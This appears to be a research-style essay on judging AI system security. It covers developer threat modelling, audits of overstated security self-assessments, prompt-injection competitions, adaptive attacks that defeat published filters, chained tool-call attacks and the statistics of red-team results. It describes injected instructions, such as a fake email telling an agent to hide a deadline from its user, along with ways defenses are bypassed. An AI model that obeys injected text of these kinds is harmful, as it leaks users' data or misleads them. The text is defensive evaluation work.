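Several participants confused attacks on AI models with ordinary security problems. Asked about backdoors, one thought of a tampered software library. Another, asked about membership inference, said an attacker would first have to log in to the company's computers, although the attack requires only the model's answers. If a security questionnaire asked whether an outsider could plant a backdoor, the first participant might check the list of libraries and answer no in good faith. A questionnaire can prevent some of these errors by describing the attack instead of naming it, for example by asking whether someone who contributes training data could make the model respond to a secret trigger.

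Other participants did not think the attacks were their concern. Four of the 15 thought someone else was responsible, such as the client or another team. Seven doubted that an attacker would have the motive or the ability. Their doubts may have been justified for some products, and Bieringer and colleagues accept that harmful attacks may have been rare at the time. But one participant had already seen criminals commit "semi-automated fraud" by exploiting gaps in AI systems.

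Nine participants believed they had working defenses, but the researchers did not test those defenses. Some also had safeguards that they did not think of as safeguards. Three companies had people checking the model's work for reasons unrelated to security, although these checks can also make an attack harder. Developers like these could leave a useful safeguard off a questionnaire as easily as they could claim one that does not work.

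The exact proportions are not reliable estimates for today's developers. The sample was small, and two multinational companies declined to take part after internal risk assessments. The participants also described their own models and data pipelines, whereas a developer building the email assistant today would need to understand prompt injection and tool permissions.

### Can language models fill the gaps?

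Developers who lack this knowledge can now ask a language model to draft the threat model. In *Auspex* (2025), experts reviewed drafts from an AI assistant built for this purpose and judged whether each threat was realistic and whether it was a false positive. They mostly agreed that the drafts were good, that the individual threats were realistic and that the assistant improved their work. Their ratings of the threats are evidence about precision but not recall, because experts can approve every threat on a list that leaves others out.

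*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results from testing eight models in 52 configurations on STRIDE analysis of 5G mobile networks. Models with extra training in telecommunications or cybersecurity did not consistently beat their general-purpose counterparts. Larger models usually did better, but not by enough to make their threat modeling reliable. The method of choosing each next word also significantly affected whether the output was valid, so a team could get a noticeably different threat model by changing a setting unrelated to its system. These results cover only those eight models and one field, and newer models may do better.

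There is less evidence on threat models of applications that contain a language model. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) proposes a tool for creating them, but the researchers had tried only an early prototype, and experts had not yet assessed its output. In the first test, the researchers described a simple application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and gave it vague instructions. It responded with questions about whether to analyze the whole system or one component, and which list of known threats to use. That model is now very old, so the test is a poor guide to what current models can do. The questions were reasonable, though, and a developer who does not know the answers may get a tidy analysis of the wrong part of the system.

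Someone also has to check the draft. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) designed an experiment on this and piloted it with 41 students before a planned study with professionals. Participants receive a list of threats, half real and half invented, and some also get a language model's advice on which are real. One invented threat is that an outsider could add code to a GitHub repository whose owner has set rules that block this. The researchers expect that people who trust the model's first answer will accept more of the invented threats. A developer checking the GitHub example would do better to look at the repository's settings than to rely on the model's answer.

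### Do people overstate their own security?

The errors described so far are honest mistakes. Developers may also have reasons to give favorable answers, since they may have to address any threat they write down, and a low score can lose their company a contract.

Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organizations for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*. Most of the organizations encouraged development teams to do threat modeling but rarely required it. One interviewee predicted that if it became a compliance requirement, developers "will just not write stuff down anymore." This is one person's opinion, but it describes a real difficulty with using threat models as evidence, because a team has an incentive to stop looking for threats if a long list counts against it.

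In Australia, the NSW Auditor-General's *Compliance with the NSW Cyber Security Policy* describes an audit that set out to verify the scores state agencies had given their own security. According to iTnews' *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds*, all nine agencies had overstated their performance on at least one of 20 mandatory requirements. Seven could not provide evidence for their ratings on the Essential Eight, a set of basic protections such as installing software updates and keeping backups. Seven had also signed the standard compliance statement without adapting it to their actual situation.

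The first of these findings is less serious than it sounds, because the agencies may have been right about most of the 20 requirements. An agency with a 10 percent chance of overstating each requirement would still overstate at least one about 88 percent of the time. The missing evidence is more serious, although a rating without evidence may still be correct.

Federal audits in Australia had similar results. Of 18 federal bodies, five said they had reached the required level, but auditors found appropriate evidence for only one, according to iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year*. The Australian National Audit Office's *Cyber Security Strategies of Non-Corporate Commonwealth Entities* (2021) found that, of three bodies that had reported fully implementing particular protections, two were wrong about one of them. The office has complained of a "persistent optimism bias"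 in such ratings, according to iTnews' *Gov should seek 'external assurance' of cyber security maturity*. But the office's earlier *Cyber Resilience* audit found that two of three bodies had rated themselves accurately.

Independent reviewers of 58 critical British government systems found significant gaps, according to the National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. This is weaker evidence of overstatement, because the departments may have known about and reported the gaps.

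The United States has had trouble with self-assessment by defense contractors. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently meeting requirements for protecting sensitive information, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The Pentagon responded with a program that requires outside assessments for some contracts. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that the Trump administration suspended the program phase due to begin in November 2026.

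A survey commissioned by CyberSheath found that contractors' self-assessment scores were at a record high, but only 65 percent of contractors were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 89 percent a year earlier and 94 percent in 2024. CyberSheath sells compliance services, so it benefits from such doubts. The drop also does not prove that the scores became less accurate, because contractors may have learned more about what the requirements involve.

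None of these audits can separate dishonesty from carelessness or misunderstanding. They also covered conventional protections at public bodies and defense contractors, so their error rates should not be applied to companies that build AI. They are still relevant to those companies because organizations gave unsupported answers even to questions that records could settle. A company that cannot show when it installed its updates may well have no better basis for saying that its model resists prompt injection, which is harder to establish. However, developers in an internal design review have less to gain from a good score than a contractor bidding for work, and may be more candid.

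### The case for asking developers anyway

Outside assessment is expensive and does not guarantee accuracy. The Pentagon estimates that an assessment in its program costs between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. It relies on about 200,000 companies, roughly three quarters of them small businesses, and GAO warns that there may not be enough private assessors. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) audited the program and found that the Pentagon had no process for verifying that only qualified assessors were authorized. An assessor who does not understand the system can also make mistakes that its builders would not.

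Developers know things an outsider would take a long time to discover. Six of the people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed described projects with several uses of machine learning or several data pipelines. A tester who saw only the final output might not suspect this. In the automotive study, the team that found more high-priority threats also relied more on its domain expert, an employee who knew the design well.

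Developers can also answer questions before there is anything to attack, when changes are easy to make, and even an incomplete analysis can improve a design. In the third year of the study by Scandariato and colleagues, four teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. The teams first assumed that some kind of login existed. After using STRIDE, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, encrypted transmission of login details, and sessions that expire. Their designs improved even though they overlooked 69 percent of the threats on the reference list. Part of the improvement may have come from looking at the system a second time, and four teams are too few to be sure.

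The Dutch specialists told Verreydt and colleagues that a penetration test is simpler with a threat model, and that the tests tend to find problems the development team had already identified but never fixed.

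## Which questions can be answered only by attacking the system?

Even an honest developer with complete records could not look up whether the email assistant will obey a stranger's instructions. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule that decides how the program treats an input, and a reviewer can read that rule. Nobody writes such a rule for a trained model. Training adjusts the model's internal values, billions of them in a large language model, and the response to a hostile message depends on all of them together. Developers may have every value on file, but they still have to send the model a particular message to learn how it responds.

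Agents make this harder, as *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) explains. A language model's output can vary between runs, and each output determines the agent's next step, so developers cannot match each input to a fixed set of actions. The paper calls weaknesses such as prompt injection "insecure features rather than bugs" because the model's ability to follow plain-language instructions makes it both useful and vulnerable.

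To learn how the assistant handles messages meant to fool it, someone has to write such messages and send them. Ordinary customers do not try to fool it, so a year of clean logs is weak evidence about how it would respond to someone who does.

### Injected instructions

If a reviewer asks whether the assistant would obey an instruction hidden in an email, the developers might answer that the supplier trained the model to ignore such instructions and that their own prompt tells it to treat emails as data. Even if both statements are true, one email that gets the assistant to reveal another customer's record would show that the protection is inadequate.

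Public competitions have produced many such observations. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 simulated deployments, in fields such as finance and health care, and 22 models acting as agents in them. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack the agents for a share of $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts led an agent to break its policy, for instance by showing a user somebody else's medical records, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of violation tested. Attacks placed in material that the agent read, such as a log file, succeeded 27.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat, so a developer who tested only the chat window would have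 greatly underestimated the agents' vulnerability.

Those models are now old, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a fake marketing email told an agent to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary, so the user would see a normal-looking summary and miss the deadline. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

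The competition now recurs, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the newest models resist most of its participants' attacks. Fewer than 1 percent of the attacks carried over from it succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent. By the fall of 2026, a developer could reasonably have answered that the problem was almost solved for a leading model.

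In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested that answer at Google DeepMind. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent does a task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker controls part of the text returned by one of the agent's tools. The attacker wins if the agent then makes a specified call to an unrelated tool, such as one that records a blood pressure reading. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes, built on each other's best attempts, and had at most 320 tries per scenario.

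The results depended heavily on which model did the attacking. When any of three older Gemini models attacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon, no attack succeeded within the first 150 tries in any of the 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 by the end. Attacks succeeded in 90 scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 99 against each of three leading open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash).

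These figures overstate the danger to a finished product. The researchers had switched off Google's defenses outside the model, and a model may do something pointless, like recording a blood pressure reading, more readily than something plainly harmful. But a developer whose best attacking model was one generation older would have found no failures in Gemini 4 Argon and reported that in good faith.

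### Filters and attackers who know them

Many products filter out hostile text before it reaches the model. Developers might say the filter works because it blocked every attack in a standard collection. They would be wrong if someone who knows how the filter works, and can revise a message after each rejection, gets an attack through.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran this test on 12 published defenses, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants forbidden content. The designers of most of these defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero, after testing against fixed collections of old attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues instead chose a method to suit each defense. In some cases, a program searched for attacks by scoring each attempt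 and building on the best ones. In others, they trained a model to attack by rewarding its successes. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the 12 defenses failed more than 90 percent of the time. The table gives results for the prompt injection defenses that were attacked by automated search.

| Defense | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
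|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% (as low as 1% for fixed attacks) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% (as low as 1% for fixed attacks) |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% (2% for fixed attacks) |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens the text | Above 90% for each |
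| PIGuard | A separate model screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The MELON result is the most direct evidence of what an attacker gains by knowing the design. Keeping the design secret helped a little, but three quarters of the attacks succeeded without that knowledge.

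In the automated attacks on filters, the attacker saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage real attackers may lack. Someone emailing the customer-service assistant might see only whether a reply arrived. However, the human participants also beat every defense they faced, even with limited feedback.

Many of the messages that got past the filters read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they block unsophisticated attackers.

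Other researchers have found the same gap with different attacks, although not always such a large one. In tests on a small model, Qwen3-4B, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 percent of the time. A fixed test can also favor the wrong defense. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two ways of training models to resist injection. On GPT-OSS-20B, an attacker trained on the defended model succeeded 57.4 percent of the time against the method that did better on fixed tests, and 37.0 percent of the time against the other method.

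A low attack success rate may not be due to the defense. In *AutoDojo* (2026), fixed attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time with no added protection, so any filter, even one that did nothing, would have appeared effective on that test.

Filters written as ordinary code can do much better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds as it tried to extract secrets from nine setups with different defenses. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used application code to check each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Code that checks outgoing text for known secrets has a much narrower job than a model that must decide whether a stranger's email is hostile. Developers could have predicted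 from the design that this filter would do better, but they would still need to test whether it catches a secret in altered form.

### Training data

Suppose the company also trained the assistant's model on old correspondence with customers. The developers might say that no outsider can open the archive and that they taught the model not to repeat personal details. Their answer would be wrong if a tester got the assistant to reproduce a passage from a real customer's letter, with details the tester could not have guessed.

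If records show that the letters were never in the training data, the model cannot have memorized them from there. If the letters were included, developers need experiments to find out how much of them an outsider can extract, unless they used a training method that provably limits this.

Developers should be cautious about reassuring experiments too. Nasr and colleagues describe how later researchers broke defenses that had looked sound, including defenses against membership inference and "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a trained model forget something. Nasr and colleagues did not try to extract training data themselves, and this history doesn't show how often the email assistant would leak letters. But it is a good reason to ask who tried to extract them and how hard they tried.

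### Harmless parts in combination

Developers who have reviewed every tool an agent can use may answer that none is dangerous and still miss an attack that combines several of them. Kurakin and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which an attacker gets an agent to list the files in a folder, encrypt them and delete the originals. Each step is a routine job for a system administrator, but carried out in sequence they amount to a ransomware attack.

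Developers can look for dangerous combinations of tool calls without testing the system, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. An agent with ten tools has 1,000 possible sequences of three calls, and one with 30 tools has 27,000, without counting the different files or customers each call could affect. Developers can use permissions to set an upper limit on the damage, but they have to attack the system to find out whether a stranger can get the model to carry out a particular harmful sequence.

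OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on a working product. OpenAI trained the GPT-Red model to attack other models, and one of its targets was an AI agent that orders stock and sets prices for a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, the lowest price the system allowed. A reviewer checking each action separately would have found that the order and the price were both permitted. GPT-Red also got the agent to cancel another customer's order. It had first practiced on a close simulation in which it could see the agent's tool calls, which an ordinary customer could not do.

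In their experiment, Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals. A model that has learned to refuse only requests that look dangerous might accept each harmless-looking step of a harmful sequence. The researchers tested the actions individually, so their success rates do not show how often a whole sequence would work.

### The same model in different agents

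Even accurate test results from a supplier can badly mislead a company that rents a model and relies on them instead of attacking its own product, because results for one model can differ enormously between products. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at prompt injection failed. In an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

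Bazinska and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping the agents the same and changing the model. They designed ten agents and reproduced the exact information each would pass to its model at the moment of an attack. Each agent had three versions: one with a basic prompt, one with a more detailed prompt, and one with a basic prompt plus a second check by the same model. To get realistic attacks, they turned the task into a game. Its 947 players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded, and the researchers kept the strongest 210.

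They then tested 34 models. Each model faced 21 attacks in each of the 30 settings, five times each, for a total of 3,150 responses per model. Each response was scored from 0 to 1 for how fully the attack achieved its aim, and the average was the model's vulnerability score.

A developer could not have predicted the ranking from the models' specifications. Larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models tended to be safer, but the two most capable ranked eighth and fourteenth. Letting a model reason before it answered improved safety in most cases but reduced it for some of the smallest models. In the 2025 Gray Swan competition, however, reasoning had no consistent benefit. The ranking also changed with the type of attack, so a model that is good at protecting its instructions may be a poor choice for an agent that uses tools.

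The researchers tested the 34 models on a set of attacks chosen in advance, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested, so the ranking is out of date. The finding about attack quality is more durable. The 210 selected attacks had an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the weaker set the researchers made public. Anyone who tested a model with only the public set would have thought it much safer than it was.

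A good agent design can make the choice of model matter less for security. In *SecureGARD* (2026), explicit rules outside the model govern what the agent may do. No attack succeeded with any of the five models tested, although they completed between 23.4 and 61.4 percent of ordinary tasks. *CAITLYN* (2026) tried nine models in one defended coding agent and found attack success rates between 0 and 3.3 percent. Both comparisons used benchmark attacks, so they are stronger evidence that the choice of model made little difference on those attacks than that the designs would withstand an attacker who had studied them.

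### Can developers run the attacks themselves?

Red-team testing suits certain questions because answering them requires attacking the system. A developer's own staff can do this too, and some developers do it better than outsiders.

The best example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI used to attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues describe. It succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers. Dziemian and colleagues had called their results an upper bound on what a single-turn attack could do, because participants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would. GPT-Red's results show that knowing more about a target does not make up for limited skill.

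Less than a year earlier, human attackers had outperformed automated ones. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found that people collectively succeeded every time, while the researchers' automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. GPT-Red used far more computing power than that search, comparable to some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, and few outside testers could afford that much. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red private to prevent criminals from using it, so independent testers have no access to it.

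Developers also have better access than outsiders, who usually cannot see a model's reasoning. When Kurakin and colleagues let an attacking model read the target's reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell from 100 to 92 percent. Nasr and colleagues advise anyone who designs a defense to spend time trying to break it by hand, because the designer is often in the best position to find its weaknesses.

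In-house attacks are a weaker test when the attacker also helps to train the model. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That is a large improvement, but an attacker it wasn't trained against might succeed more often by using different methods. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and third-party testers.

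In-house testers also have to recognize when an attack has failed for reasons unrelated to the defense. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist prompt injection, tests it with an adaptive attack that learns from its successes. In most setups the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims only that its method resists fixed attacks.

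### What independent testers add

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, outsiders broke defenses that their designers had reported as nearly perfect, but the outsiders also used much stronger attacks. The designers might have found the same failures with those attacks, so the paper is weaker evidence for independent testing than it appears. Measuring the value of independence separately would require giving an inside team and an outside team the same system, tools, information and time. Neither Nasr and colleagues nor the competition organizers set out to do this.

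One good reason to still want outsiders is that they have more incentive to keep attacking. The designers of a defense want it to hold, and they can easily stop after a reasonable number of failed attacks. Competition entrants win money only when they break something. A company could pay its own staff the same way, but their managers would still be under pressure to launch the product.

The range of people who take part also matters. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A company with a red team of five cannot easily tell whether it employs anyone that skilled, whereas an open competition gives such people a reason to enter.

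Outsiders can also correct the emphasis in a company's own report. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which covers two models released in 2026, says that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic disclosed this but placed it beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers relied on results Anthropic had published, so their criticism is about presentation, not concealment. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

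Someone also has to decide whether an attack worked. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of an outside researcher's examples of harmful output, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well have been right, since outside researchers can exaggerate too, but it was judging a complaint about its own product. The 2025 Gray Swan competition had a better arrangement, in which automated judges made the first decision and experts from the British and American government institutes could hear appeals.

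Independent testers can also put competing products through the same test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models and keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. Companies that publish only their own results often use different scenarios and count successes differently, so customers cannot easily compare the results.

Few of these testers are completely independent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the 2025 competition, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the report on the later one. This does not make the results wrong, and some were unflattering to the sponsors. But a buyer should ask who paid for a test and whether the company could have prevented publication of the results.

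An outside team also needs enough access to do the job. Many competitions use simulated agents, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a new three-week Gray Swan contest, with large prizes, that targets agents as companies deploy them. Nasr and colleagues urge companies to give human testers the details of every defense. Without those details, an outside team may find fewer problems than the company's own staff would, and the company could advertise the result as independent confirmation that its product is safe.

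## What do successful and failed attacks prove?

Suppose a tester emails the customer-service assistant and gets another customer's home address in the reply. If a colleague sends the same message and also gets an address, they have proved that the assistant can leak records, even if every later attack fails. If the tester instead sends 500 hostile emails and none of them works, the assistant may be secure, or the tester may not have thought of the email that would work. Researchers call this a null result. They can use it to estimate an upper limit on how often similar attacks would succeed, but not to prove that every attack would fail.

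### What a successful attack proves

A reproduced success applies to the version the tester attacked. If the company has since changed the prompt, the model or the database permissions, someone has to send the email again to find out whether the new version leaks. One success is also poor evidence of how many other emails would work.

A reported success can also be false. Automated tests rely on a judge (a program, model or person) to decide whether each attack worked, and judges make mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported many successful jailbreaks. When the researchers read the responses, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, and the phrase had triggered the judge's error.

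Such errors swamp the results when real successes are rare. Let π be the share of attempts that really succeed, η the chance that the judge flags a real success, and φ the chance that it flags a harmless response. The share of flagged responses that are real successes is then

πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

*Agentic Security* estimates that simple pattern-matching judges flag roughly 90 percent of real successes (η = 0.9) and wrongly flag roughly 30 percent of harmless responses (φ = 0.3). If 10 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, such a judge will flag nine of them, along with 297 of the 990 harmless responses, so about 3 percent of the reported successes will be real.

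A judge can also miss real successes and so produce a false null result. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) tested OpenAI's moderation tool as a judge on 1,040 responses, 48 of which were labeled "successful." The tool flagged three responses, none of them among the 48. It detects toxic language, but most of the successful responses gave harmful instructions without using any.

Testers of the email assistant can avoid most of these errors by adding a fake customer with an invented address to the database and having a program search all outgoing mail for that address. If the address appears in a reply to somebody else, the attack worked. The program could still miss the address if the assistant translated or encoded it.

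### What a null result rules out

Assume that every attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, set that chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

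Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact formula to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all 520, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate were higher, the model would have had less than a 5 percent chance of refusing all 520.

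Whether 0.57 percent is low enough depends on how many attacks the system will face. At a rate just under the bound, about 57 of every 10,000 such attacks would succeed.

Choosing *n* is often harder than applying the formula. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test of the model as a browser agent with its strongest safeguards switched on. The attacker made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and none succeeded. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.27 percent per attempt. But ten attempts in one scenario have a lot in common, so it is safer to count each scenario as a single trial. That gives an upper bound of 2.7 percent on the chance that an attack would succeed within ten attempts in a new scenario of the same kind. Neither figure covers attacks written specifically for Fable 5.1, because the testers had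 developed theirs against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Benchmarks have the same problem when their designers write many prompts from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If 520 prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of just 0.1, they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

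### How much should a null result change a reviewer's mind?

An upper bound doesn't tell a reviewer how much more confident to be after the test than before it. Kaur works this out by comparing two hypotheses, that the failure rate is some worrying figure *p* or that it is half that. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting it under the first hypothesis divided by the chance under the second:

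Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

The reviewer multiplies the odds of the worrying rate by Λ. Suppose the odds start even and the system passes 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, Λ is 0.07, and the probability of that rate falls from 50 percent to about 7 percent, so the result is strong evidence against a weakness that common. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 44 percent, so the same result is almost no evidence against the weakness.

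Kaur's sample sizes show how quickly the work grows. The last column uses a different standard, under which a system with the worrying rate must have less than a 5 percent chance of passing.

| Worrying rate | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut the odds tenfold | Prompts to cut the odds a hundredfold | Prompts to keep a false pass below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
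| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

The reviewer can choose a column by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the system is unsafe start out even, the test has to cut those odds a hundredfold. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as a practical maximum. With that many, a clean result can't halve the odds of a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, so a company worried about something that rare needs another kind of evidence. Anthropic reached a similar view about its own tests of Claude, writing that some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterize well.

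Kaur also calculates the worrying failure rate at which a clean result and a single observed failure are equally strong evidence. For 520 prompts, this is about 1 in 750, and above that rate the clean result is stronger. At a worrying rate of 1 in 100, a reviewer would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, or between two and three if the true rate were half that. Seeing only one failure is therefore also evidence for the lower rate, though weaker than seeing none. The finding does not mean that a clean test can outweigh a known failure. The two results support opposite conclusions only when the worrying rate is below about 1 in 375.

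All of this concerns how often a system fails. If a reviewer instead wants to know whether a stranger can get at the email assistant's customer records, one reproduced leak is enough to show that this is possible.

Kaur acknowledges several limits of the analysis. The mathematics is elementary, and its central formula comes from a 1983 medical article about trials with no adverse events. The failure rates are assumptions, so the table shows how many prompts a given rate would require, not the rate of any real system. The calculations also assume that trials are independent and that test prompts resemble what the system will receive in use. When Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries were ordinary ones, and Kaur knows of no large public collection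 of real attacks to compare with. This gap is a particular problem in security, because attackers choose their inputs and can avoid any that they know will fail.

### Why an adaptive campaign counts as one trial

When a skilled red-teamer sends 100 emails, each one builds on the reply to the last, so if the tester starts from a wrong idea about the assistant, all 100 may fail for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. To run a second trial, the company needs a different tester, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over.

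A tester who counted the 100 failures separately would claim an upper bound of about 3 percent. The same formula gives 95 percent for one failed campaign, which rules out almost nothing, and 45 percent for five independent failed campaigns. The last two figures are upper bounds on the chance that a campaign succeeds, not on the chance that a single email does.

A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence if the testers would very probably have broken a weak system. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign reports success against an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the chance that it reports success against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a failed campaign is

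Λ = (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, one failed campaign cuts the odds of an unsafe system ninefold. At a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. If *q*₀ is instead 0.85, five failed campaigns together are weaker evidence than that one. If the two chances are equal, Λ is 1 and the reviewer learns nothing. Kaur invented these values to illustrate the formula.

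A high attack success rate doesn't show that a test is good, because testers can get one against an acceptable system by defining success too loosely. Suppose they count every reply that repeats some of the attacker's wording. A safe email assistant will often do that when it quotes a customer's question, so the red team will report a high rate against any assistant it tries.

To estimate *q*₁, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. The email assistant's owner could make a copy with one safeguard removed and give the red team both versions without revealing which is which. If the testers can't break the weakened copy, their failure to break the real one is little evidence that it is secure. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests succeed against those models.

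The weakness in the control also has to be about as hard to exploit as the one the owner is worried about. Breaking a copy with no safeguards would show only that the testers can find an easy opening. Estimating *q*₀ is even harder, because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable.

As in Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini, the results in Anthropic's system card depended heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had 200 attempts against Claude Opus 5 in each of 40 coding scenarios. The model had no special protection from prompt injection, and 2.68 percent of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93 percent of its attempts succeeded in the same scenarios. Anthropic considers this a stress test, not a forecast, because both versions had been trained on the test scenarios and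 real attackers could not train on them.

### Repeated tries and reused attacks

If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 tries. An attacker can easily send 100 emails, so a defense that lets 1 percent of attacks succeed would protect the assistant's database poorly.

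Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate the chance that repeated attempts will produce a success. At 2.68 percent per attempt, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success in any given scenario. The first version of Shade should therefore have broken Opus 5 in nearly all 40 scenarios, but it did so in 27. Its successes were concentrated in some scenarios, while all 200 attempts failed in 13 others. The Opus 4.6 figures that VentureBeat reported show the same pattern. At the single-attempt rate, 25 independent attempts would almost certainly have produced a success, but success was not almost certain even with 200 real attempts.

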